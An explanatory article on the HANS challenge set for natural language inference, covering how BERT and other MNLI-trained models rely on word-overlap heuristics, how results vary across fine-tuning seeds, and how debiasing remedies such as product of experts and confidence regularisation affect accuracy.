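McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, choosing ones that represent sentences in different ways. DAM ignores word order, so lexical overlap is an obvious heuristic for it to adopt. ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree supplied with the sentence. Only BERT was extensively pretrained.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
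|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAM | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answer "entailment" almost every time. SPINN has the lowest accuracy on MNLI but does better than DAM and ESIM on non-entailed subsequences and constituents, probably because it uses a parse tree, which groups words that belong together. All four models learned from the same labelled data, so MNLI must contain some evidence against the heuristics, and SPINN's design lets it use that evidence.

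BERT's averages hide large differences between templates. This table gives its accuracy on the fifteen that produce non-entailed hypotheses, with an example of each:

| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| Lexical overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
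| Lexical overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Lexical overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
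| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
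| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
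| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

The most striking result is the 0 per cent in the first row, where subject and object swap places. Earlier tests had found the same pretrained BERT good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires finding the subject. McCoy and colleagues think it unlikely that fine-tuning on MNLI, a far smaller corpus than BERT's pretraining text, erased this ability. More probably, BERT still had the information but had not learned from MNLI that it matters for inference.

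In one of BERT's best results, on pairs with two nouns joined by "and", it correctly rejected 39 per cent of the non-entailed hypotheses. But it also wrongly rejected 23 per cent of the matching entailed ones, so the 39 per cent overstates how well it told the two apart.

BERT's result for clauses under "if" and "unless" is more impressive. It correctly labelled about half of those hypotheses as not entailed (49 per cent in the paper's text, 50 in its table), and it wrongly gave that label to almost none of the entailed hypotheses, which are clauses that follow words like "because". But it never gave that label to the other clause of a conditional sentence. For example, it labelled "The lawyer danced" as entailed by "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced".

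These percentages also depend on the training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5 to 55 per cent across runs.

### Human scores and disputable labels

Some HANS sentences are awkward enough to confuse people. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave a sample to 200 crowd workers, along with ten easy control questions, such as whether a sentence entails itself. They excluded anyone who missed any control question, which left 95 workers. Those workers' average accuracy on HANS was 76 per cent. An earlier study had measured 92 per cent on MNLI for workers from the same platform. Three linguists who did not know the dataset averaged 97 per cent on HANS.

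The workers scored 75 per cent on entailed pairs and 77 per cent on non-entailed ones. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the heuristics probably did not cause the workers' mistakes, because people who followed them would have done much worse on non-entailed pairs. Their argument is convincing for HANS as a whole but not for every template. Psychologists have found that some readers of "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" later say that Jerry played the violin. The HANS pair about actors who "presented the doctors" has the same structure, so a few templates may mislead people much as they mislead models, and an average over all templates could hide this.

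The linguists' score of 97 per cent suggests that few labels are wrong under a careful reading, since each linguist disagreed with only three or four of the 114 HANS labels they judged. Some labels are still open to argument. HANS treats "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" as entailing that the actor slept, but an event introduced by "before" may never happen, as when someone leaves before a speech that is then cancelled. Many readers would also accept, at least in conversation, that the lawyer saw the banker if the tourists said so.

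These disputes hardly affect the main finding. The "before" pair belongs to the entailed half, where the models score almost perfectly. Even without the non-entailed templates that involve reported speech, "probably" or a confusing sentence structure, BERT would still score 0 per cent on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, where its answer is clearly wrong.

### Does failure prove that a model uses the heuristic?

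McCoy and colleagues claim only that the models' behavior is consistent with the heuristics. This caution is justified because every HANS pair has complete word overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any pair of short, plain sentences would get the same scores without comparing their words.

An experiment on the training data makes that alternative less likely. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked MNLI's neutral and contradictory pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. After they removed the highest-ranked pairs, amounting to 6.4 per cent of the training data, and retrained the models, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50 per cent on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random had no such effect. The link between overlap and labels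 in MNLI therefore does influence how models perform on HANS.

BERT can't be following a strict overlap rule, because that would give it 0 per cent on all fifteen non-entailed templates, and it does better than that on some. It also does worse on non-entailed subsequences than on non-entailed constituents, although the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues say that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may have learned a broad rule with exceptions for some kinds of clause.

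Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI training pairs on which BERT had low confidence and inserted random characters into 30 per cent of the content words. BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 points on contradictions, which suggests that it was answering "entailment" more often. A model that relies on word overlap should give that answer less often, because the insertions reduce the number of matching words. Swapping, deleting or replacing characters also raised accuracy on entailed pairs and lowered it on contradictions.

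Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the damage may have hidden the subtle evidence BERT needs to reject a hypothesis, so it relied on the remaining word overlap. If so, BERT predicts "entailment" by default when a pair shares some words, unless it detects specific evidence for another answer. This would also explain its HANS scores, including the exceptions for "if" and "unless", at least as well as the three heuristics do.

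### Retraining on HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues next tested whether different training data would improve the same models. They generated 30,000 new pairs from the thirty HANS templates, excluding any already in HANS, and added them to MNLI, which made the training set about 8 per cent larger. After retraining, BERT scored 100 per cent in all six parts of HANS. ESIM scored at least 99 per cent in each part and SPINN at least 90. DAM, which cannot distinguish "The senators mentioned the artist" from "The artist mentioned the senators", scored only 26 per cent on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

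With the extra data, BERT and ESIM each gained 0.3 points on MNLI, while SPINN lost about 3 points and DAM lost more than 6.

A perfect score on familiar templates may only mean that a model has memorised them. To check, the researchers retrained each model five more times, each time leaving out a different six templates and testing the model on those. Averaged over the withheld templates, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 56 per cent, up from 12 per cent when trained on MNLI alone. Its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98 to 73 per cent, so part of the improvement came from answering "non-entailment" more often, whether or not that was correct.

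For six constructions, a single run left out both the entailed and the non-entailed template. A model that has learned the difference should score well on both:

| Withheld construction | BERT, not entailed | BERT, entailed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prepositional phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 97% | 100% |
| Relative clause, as in "the actors that danced" | 84% | 100% |
| Adverb, such as "probably" or "certainly" | 84% | 96% |
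| Clause after a verb, such as "said that" or "remembered that" | 98% | 43% |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" or "because" | 100% | 3% |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 17% | 97% |

BERT passes this test for the first three constructions. Its 100 per cent on clauses after "unless" is almost no evidence that it can tell which clauses are entailed, because it also rejected 97 per cent of the clauses after words like "because", which the premise does entail.

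The failure was even clearer with passives. When trained on MNLI alone, BERT got all the entailed passives right. In one run, the training data contained non-entailed passive pairs but no entailed ones, and BERT then got 0 per cent of the entailed passives right. It had apparently replaced its old heuristic with a new one, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another team's sentence pairs, which were built from comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28 to 73 per cent when the sentences were short, but only from 26 to 33 per cent when they were long. The researchers suspect that accuracy rose more on short sentences because most HANS sentences are short. Training on pairs made from templates therefore helps BERT with other kinds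 of pairs, but only to a limited extent.

### Subpopulation shift or generated data?

Tran and colleagues classify HANS as a pure subpopulation shift, which would require it to contain the same kind of pairs as some part of MNLI, only in a larger share. The obvious candidate is pairs with complete word overlap but no entailment. These make up half of HANS, while McCoy and colleagues count 261 of them among MNLI's training pairs, or 0.07 per cent. Tu and colleagues count 727, perhaps because they matched words differently, but even that is less than 0.2 per cent.

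Tu and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. In their removal experiment, accuracy on HANS depended on the non-entailed pairs with high word overlap in MNLI. During training, BERT's average accuracy on MNLI stopped rising by about the fifth pass through the data, while its accuracy on such pairs in MNLI and on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) gives further evidence that HANS has something in common with MNLI. BERT's average accuracy on HANS rose by roughly 8 points, to 70.5 per cent, after further training on rare MNLI pairs that a simple bag-of-words model had failed to learn, or had learned and then forgotten.

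However, MNLI and HANS differ in the kinds of pairs in this group as well as in their number. About half of MNLI's 261 exceptions depend on a negation, which none of the HANS templates uses, and others come from long sentences about Enron executives or education reform. HANS sentences average nine words and are about people such as doctors, senators and tourists. When Tu and colleagues trained models on part of HANS, every model quickly reached 100 per cent on the rest, which would be very surprising for a varied sample of English. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls HANS a generated shift, meaning that the training data are natural but researchers designed the test data to have a particular property.

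The two descriptions are compatible, since one is about what HANS is meant to represent and the other is about how researchers made it. HANS is best understood as an artificial test of a real but rare weakness. It can show that a model neglects word order, but its overall score does not estimate how often the model will go wrong on natural sentences with high overlap. This is because each of the fifteen non-entailed templates counts equally, although reported speech is common in news and sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced" are rare anywhere. For a developer who wants to check claims against news articles, BERT's 22 per cent on "said that" is more useful than its average over all fifteen.

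## A hundred fine-tunings of BERT: equal on MNLI, unequal on HANS

In 2019 McCoy and colleagues published one score for BERT on each HANS template. But fine-tuning involves chance, so a second BERT fine-tuned on the same data ends up with different weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen therefore fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI a hundred times for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. All of the models scored about 84 per cent on MNLI, but on some HANS templates one model got almost every pair wrong while another got most of them right.

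### What changed between runs

Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and made three passes through the same training pairs. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that starts a random-number generator. The seed determined the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of three labels.

Accuracy on the matched development set ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the sentence pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all hundred models labelled 6,526 correctly and 526 wrongly. Some of the official labels for those 526 are doubtful. One pair is labelled entailment although the hypothesis attributes a hospital statistic to a report that the premise never mentions.

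On HANS, every model scored at least 93 per cent on the entailed pairs of each heuristic. The large differences were on the non-entailed pairs:

| Non-entailed pairs | 2019 score | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Lexical overlap, all** | 16% | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
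| Relative clause | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |
| **Subsequence, all** | 4% | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 |
| **Constituent, all** | 16% | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 |
| Clause after a word such as "unless" | 50% | 14% | 41% | 70% | 12 |
| Clause after a verb, as in "said that" | 22% | 2% | 17% | 42% | 8 |

The 2019 scores all lie within these ranges, but some are not typical of BERT. The 0 per cent on swapped subjects and objects was unlucky, since the average run scored 19 per cent and the best scored 66. The 0 per cent on passives was typical, since no run scored above 4 per cent.

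Some runs had learned more about word order than others. A tendency to answer "non-entailment" more often explains little of the range for lexical overlap, because the best run rejected 55 per cent of the non-entailed hypotheses, while no run wrongly rejected more than 7 per cent of the entailed ones.

### Why the training data do not settle it

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the correct labels, averaged over the training pairs. Few of MNLI's training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, so two models can treat word order very differently and have almost the same loss. Ordinary training has no other criterion for choosing between them, so random factors such as the order of the training pairs can decide which one results.

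McCoy, Min and Linzen think the loss probably has many local minima, meaning sets of weights that no small change would improve, and that BERT is about equally likely to end up in any of them. They suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences, or training data with more examples of the neglected constructions. They argue that people seem to have such preferences, since children hear very different sentences but learn much the same grammar.

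Short training may also contribute to the differences on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) uses nearly the same set-up and reports that fine-tuning for more than ten passes significantly improves HANS scores. The hundred models were trained for only three passes, so some may have learned less from the rare exceptions than others. But longer training could raise the average score without making the models more alike.

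### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. Such models may behave very differently on other data, and researchers cannot tell this from the held-out score.

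They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended task. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for those photographs had to use them. Retraining that classifier with a new seed should produce the same fault, whereas with underspecification the fault varies from one run to the next.

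By this standard, BERT's trouble with swapped subjects and objects is largely due to underspecification, because some runs did far better than others without doing worse on MNLI. Its trouble with passives has a cause that all the runs share, which could lie in MNLI or in the pretrained BERT they all started from.

To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large (340 million parameters) with five seeds and fine-tuned each version on MNLI 20 times. Accuracy stayed between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the matched set and between 83.8 and 84.7 per cent on the mismatched set. HANS scores varied much more, both between pretrained versions and between fine-tunings of the same version. The reported statistics imply that the pretraining seed accounted for about a sixth of the variance on HANS, so most of it arose during fine-tuning.

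The rank correlation between matched MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. For HANS accuracy, choosing the run with the best MNLI score would have been little better than choosing one at random. HANS scores were also almost unrelated to scores on other difficult inference tests, such as pairs with spelling errors or added negations, so a run that does well on HANS is not generally more robust.

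The same team found a similar pattern in a task where models decide which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent in every run, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Some models relied on stereotypes much more than others without being more accurate.

Pretraining can matter more than it did for BERT-large on HANS. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. They had similar pretraining losses, and the median model reached 89 per cent on the fine-tuning task, but 216 showed no measurable generalisation beyond that task. When the researchers fine-tuned seven models 14 times each, only the borderline ones varied much between runs.

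### Two groups among the hundred models

The hundred BERTs might be slight variations on one solution, or they might be separate solutions. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, investigated this by blending the weights of pairs of models. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, a blend has the weights

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of the two models' weights. Two equally good models are linearly connected if the loss does not rise anywhere between them. If it does rise, there is a barrier, and its height is the largest amount by which a blend's loss exceeds the corresponding weighted average of the two original losses. Suppose both models have a loss of 0.45 and the halfway blend has a loss of 0.60. The barrier is then at least 0.15 high.

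For each pair of models, Juneja and colleagues tested blends at steps of one tenth on the same 512 MNLI development examples and recorded the highest barrier on any stretch of the line. Without using HANS, they then grouped the models so that barriers within a group were low.

The models fell into two groups, one of 88 and one of 12. The larger group averaged 84.4 per cent accuracy on MNLI and 30.1 per cent on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, while the smaller group averaged 83.9 and 9.6 per cent. No model in the smaller group scored above about 16 per cent on those pairs. The researchers conclude that the 12 models treat a sentence much like an unordered collection of words, while the other 88 use some syntactic information.

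The larger group still relied partly on heuristics. It got 70 per cent of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs wrong and tended to do worse than the smaller group on non-entailed constituent pairs. A model must recognise clauses before it can follow the constituent heuristic, so the smaller group may have done better on these pairs only because it had learned less syntax.

Going by the published figures, group membership accounts for only about 30 per cent of the total variance in lexical overlap scores on HANS. Within the larger group, the scores still had a standard deviation of 11 points. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on the lexical overlap pairs and did not form clear groups. When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT's classifier alone before fine-tuning the rest, the groups largely disappeared, but the HANS scores shifted only slightly.

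The barriers matter in practice because developers sometimes average the weights of several fine-tuned models to get a better one, and an average of two models on opposite sides of a barrier may be worse than either. More training may not bring such models together. On another task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the boundary between groups sometimes crossed it late in training, while those near the centre of a group moved further in.

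### How much two runs can differ by chance

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes BERT once in the ordinary way and once with a new method, and the second model scores 20 points higher on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. Scores on these pairs have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs of the same method. The difference between two such runs therefore has a standard deviation of √2 × 12, or about 17 points, so a gain of 20 points could easily be luck.

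Averaging over several seeds reduces this noise. If each method is run n times and single runs have standard deviation s, the difference between the two averages has standard deviation s√(2/n). The next table gives the difference that two equally good methods would exceed by chance in about one comparison in twenty. These values assume normally distributed scores, which is only a rough approximation for swapped subjects and objects, where many runs score near zero.

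| Runs of each method | All non-entailed lexical overlap | Subject and object swapped |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33 points | 47 points |
| 5 | 15 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 11 points | 15 points |
| 25 | 7 points | 9 points |

Accuracy on the whole of HANS varies less, because accuracy on the entailed half is nearly constant. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several models ten times each. BERT-base's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on HANS and 0.24 on matched MNLI. Two runs could therefore differ by about 4 points on HANS by chance.

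HANS has 30,000 pairs, which might seem enough to prevent such swings. To explain them, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model labels pair i correctly and 0 if not, and let N be the number of pairs:

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first sum measures how unpredictable each answer is by itself, and the second measures how far answers change together from run to run. If BERT's answers on HANS had varied independently, the standard deviation would have been 0.10 points instead of 1.5. Pairs from the same template tend to become right or wrong together, so generating more of them adds little information, and more training runs are needed.

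A small spread also doesn't prove that a model is good. Relative to its variation on MNLI, ESIM was very stable on HANS because it predicts "entailment" almost every time and so keeps making the same mistake.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 versions of BERT-base with different pretraining seeds, along with a statistical test for comparing methods. The test repeatedly takes random samples of the seeds and the test examples, both with replacement, and recalculates the difference between two methods each time. This shows how often the apparent advantage disappears.

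In one example, Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias. The more thorough method seemed better, with an average bias correlation of 0.19 instead of 0.26. The p-value was 0.005 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both, so the advantage could well have been due to chance. If both methods can start from the same pretrained models, the researchers recommend comparing them seed by seed, which removes some of the noise.

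### Larger models

Researchers rarely fine-tune a large model many times because doing so is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. The available results suggest that size alone does not remove the variation between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with a billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 after the same fine-tuning, depending on the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark.

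For HANS, the closest evidence comes from *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* by Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, each separately on ten different samples of 16 MNLI examples. Larger models did better on HANS's lexical overlap pairs, but results still varied widely between samples. When the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, only the largest model did well on HANS, and only with four of the ten samples. The variation between samples is not directly comparable with the variation among the hundred BERTs, which all had the same training data.

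Mosbach and colleagues also found that, for an OPT model with 13 billion parameters, accuracy on just 50 random test pairs was enough to tell which stages of training generalised well. A developer could use such a sample to choose among several runs, but would then need different data to evaluate the chosen model. Choosing this way also does little to make results repeatable. When Zhou and colleagues used 80 per cent of HANS to choose the best stage of each BERT run, average accuracy on the rest rose from 61.6 to 64.3 per cent, but the standard deviation between runs hardly changed.

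## Remedies and larger models tested on HANS

Training BERT on HANS-like pairs gave it a perfect score on HANS, but someone first had to know about the weakness and write templates for it. Other remedies are meant to make better use of MNLI itself, which contains a few hundred training pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. Most of them first train a weak model that learns little besides the heuristic, then train a stronger main model to learn what the weak one missed. With BERT-base as the main model, these methods raised accuracy on HANS from a little over 60 per cent to between 64 and 71 per cent. Larger pretrained models reached about 80 per cent without any remedy.

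### Product of experts

*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) kept its weak model shallow by giving it only a few hand-picked features, such as the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. Sanh and colleagues wanted a method that did not require knowing the heuristic in advance. They fine-tuned TinyBERT on MNLI normally and relied on its small size to keep it shallow. On HANS, the model correctly labelled 99.8 per cent of the entailed pairs and 0.4 per cent of the non-entailed pairs, almost exactly what the lexical overlap heuristic would score.

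The researchers then freeze the weak model and train the main model together with it. For each sentence pair, a product of experts combines the two models' probabilities:

p_combined = softmax(log p_weak + log p_main)

This formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training reduces the loss of the combined prediction by changing only the main model's weights. After training, the main model makes predictions alone.

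Take a pair with high word overlap and, for simplicity, only two labels. The weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.6. The products are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for entailment and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for non-entailment, so the combined probability of entailment is 0.54/0.58, or 0.93. The main model's error signal is the distance between the predicted probability of entailment and the correct value, which is 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if it does not:

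| Correct label | Error signal in ordinary training | Error signal in a product of experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Entailment | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Non-entailment | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The main model learns little from a pair when the heuristic gives the right answer. When the heuristic fails, the main model must give non-entailment a probability above 0.9 to outweigh the weak model, so training pushes it to find strong evidence, such as word order. If the weak model gives both labels a probability of 0.5, the combined probability equals the main model's own, and training proceeds as usual.

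A product of experts needs training data that includes exceptions to the shortcut. Sanh and colleagues added a code before the hypothesis in 20,000 MNLI training pairs. The code usually indicated the correct label in training but was uninformative on the test pairs. When the code was right for at least 60 per cent of the training pairs, it misled a model trained with a product of experts less than one trained in the ordinary way. As that share approached 100 per cent, the product of experts failed too, because the code was wrong on hardly any training pairs.

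Wrongly labelled pairs also get the larger error signal. If about 5.6 per cent of MNLI's training labels are wrong, as the checked pairs suggest, the training set has about 22,000 errors, far more than its few hundred exceptions to the overlap heuristic. Sanh and colleagues found that the pairs on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong were mostly ones it never learned during training. Earlier work had found many mislabelled examples among such pairs.

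### What the main model loses

This table compares ordinary BERT-base with two versions trained in a product of experts with TinyBERT. The version in the last column was also trained on the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.3. All figures are averages over six runs.

| Test pairs | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Product of experts plus ordinary loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HANS, not entailed: all | 26.7% | 56.4% | 41.4% |
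| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 10.0% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 17.8% | 53.5% | 40.1% |
| HANS, entailed: all | 98.1% | 81.1% | 94.5% |
| HANS, entailed: lexical overlap | 99.5% | 71.9% | 90.2% |
| MNLI-matched | 84.5% | 81.4% | 83.3% |
| MNLI-mismatched | 84.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

The product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by 30 points for non-entailed pairs but lowered it by 17 points for entailed ones. It also lowered accuracy on MNLI-mismatched by 3.7 points, whereas ordinary models lost at most one point when tested on new genres instead of familiar ones. Adding the ordinary training loss restored most of the accuracy on MNLI-mismatched but removed about half of the gain on non-entailed pairs.

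The formula explains much of the loss of accuracy. If training succeeds in matching the combined probabilities to the true label frequencies, the main model's probabilities are proportional to those frequencies divided by the weak model's probabilities. Among MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, 89 per cent are labelled entailment. If the weak model assigns entailment a probability of 0.89 on such pairs, and the main model finds no further evidence, the main model assigns each label 50 per cent. The combination is still correct 89 per cent of the time, but the main model used alone is no better than chance on these pairs.

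An experiment by Utama and colleagues fits this account. Their own product-of-experts model lost accuracy on MNLI mostly on pairs that the weak model could solve. When they added the weak model back for testing, accuracy on MNLI returned to BERT's usual level, but the poor performance on HANS returned too.

### Reweighting, softer labels and retraining

Example reweighting uses the weak model more simply. Researchers train the weak model, note the probability β that it gives to the correct label of each training pair, and multiply that pair's loss by 1 − β when they train the main model. With the probabilities from the earlier example, an entailed pair gets a weight of 0.1 and a non-entailed pair a weight of 0.9. The exceptions count for more only because the other pairs count for less. Published results for BERT-base depend on how the researchers chose the weights. *Increasing Robustness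 to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* lists a reweighted model with 83.5 per cent on MNLI and 69.2 on HANS, and *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) lists one with 81.4 and 68.6.

Utama and colleagues wanted the main model to keep learning from easy pairs, but with less confidence. Their method, confidence regularisation, has four steps:

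1. Fine-tune a BERT-base model, the teacher, on MNLI in the ordinary way.
2. Train the weak model on word-overlap features and record β for each pair.
3. Raise each of the teacher's label probabilities to the power 1 − β, then rescale them to add up to 1.
4. Train a new BERT-base to match the rescaled probabilities instead of the original labels.

Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. If the pair is also easy for the weak model, with β = 0.9, the target for the correct label falls to 0.61. If β is 0.1, the target falls only to 0.98. In both cases the new model still learns to prefer the correct label, which it may not do in a product of experts. On HANS, average accuracy rose from 61.1 to 69.1 per cent, while accuracy on the matched development set stayed at 84.3. On matched MNLI, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy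 fell from 9.0 to 5.4 points.

Part of this improvement came simply from having a teacher. The new model scored 64.4 per cent on HANS, 3 points above ordinary BERT, when Utama and colleagues trained it on the teacher's unscaled probabilities. It scored 65.3 per cent when they used the scaled probabilities only to weight the examples.

*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* retrains a model on forgettable examples without changing the loss or the labels. The researchers first trained a bag-of-words model for five passes through MNLI and recorded which pairs it labelled correctly after each pass. They called a pair forgettable if the model never learned it, or learned it and later got it wrong. This selected 63,390 pairs, about 16 per cent of the training set. They then fine-tuned BERT-base for three passes on all of MNLI, followed by three passes on only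 the forgettable pairs at a lower learning rate.

In MNLI as a whole, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs. Among the forgettable pairs, entailed pairs share fewer words, so training on them in the last three passes directly counteracts the heuristic. The choice of pairs mattered, since the same number of random pairs raised accuracy on HANS by less than a point. The order also mattered, as a BERT-base model trained on the forgettable pairs alone got only 68.2 per cent on MNLI and 55.4 per cent on HANS.

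Clark et al. trained the weak and main models at the same time. They added a small extra loss to encourage the weak model to learn the simple patterns in the main model's place, and a constraint to discourage the two models from learning the same information. He et al. used no separate weak model. They took a teacher model's confidence above 0.9 as a sign that a pair was too easy, and moved part of the correct label's weight to a meaningless fourth category, which they ignored after training.

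The next table gives BERT-base's accuracy before and after each remedy. The MNLI figures are for matched genres, except in the joint training row, where the figure is for mismatched genres.

| Remedy | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 84.5 → 81.4% | 62.4 → 68.8% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT, plus ordinary loss | 84.5 → 83.3% | 62.4 → 67.9% |
| Product of experts with overlap features | 84.6 → 83.0% | 61.1 → 69.2% |
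| Confidence regularisation | 84.3 → 84.3% | 61.1 → 69.1% |
| Retraining on forgettable examples | 84.4 → 83.1% | 62.9 → 70.5% |
| Joint training of weak and main models | 84.3 → 83.3% | 61.0 → 64.4% |
| Soft labels with an extra category | 84.5 → 81.2% | 62.4 → 68.1% |

Confidence regularisation seems to have no drawback here, but it did worse in a task where exceptions to the word-overlap pattern are rarer. Utama and colleagues trained models to recognise duplicate questions on Quora. The overlap features alone predicted the right answer with a confidence above 0.8 for 53 per cent of those training pairs, compared with 12 per cent in MNLI. On a test where word overlap is misleading, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on non-duplicates only from 9.8 to 19.8 per cent. A product of experts raised it to 49.9 per cent, but lowered accuracy on duplicates from 96.9 to 71.0 per cent.

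### Better syntax or fewer "entailment" answers?

A model can improve on non-entailed pairs by answering "entailment" less often. Sanh and colleagues provide the clearest case, in which they replaced TinyBERT with larger weak models. When the weak model had 41 million parameters, the main model got 97 per cent of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. But it got only 3 per cent of the entailed pairs right, and its accuracy on MNLI was 28 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The weak model was good enough at inference that the main model learned to avoid correct reasoning along with the heuristic.

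A milder form of this reversal can happen when the weak model is overconfident. Suppose again that 89 per cent of pairs with complete overlap are entailed, but the weak model gives entailment a probability of 0.95. Dividing the true frequencies by the weak model's probabilities gives 0.89/0.95 = 0.94 for entailment and 0.11/0.05 = 2.2 for non-entailment. After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, the main model gives non-entailment a probability of 70 per cent. It would label most pairs with complete overlap as non-entailment without having learned any syntax.

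A model that could not tell entailed HANS pairs from non-entailed ones would lose a point on entailed pairs for each point it gained on non-entailed pairs by rejecting more hypotheses. The remedies did better than this. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts gained 30 points on non-entailed pairs and lost 17 on entailed ones, so the main model could tell them apart to some extent.

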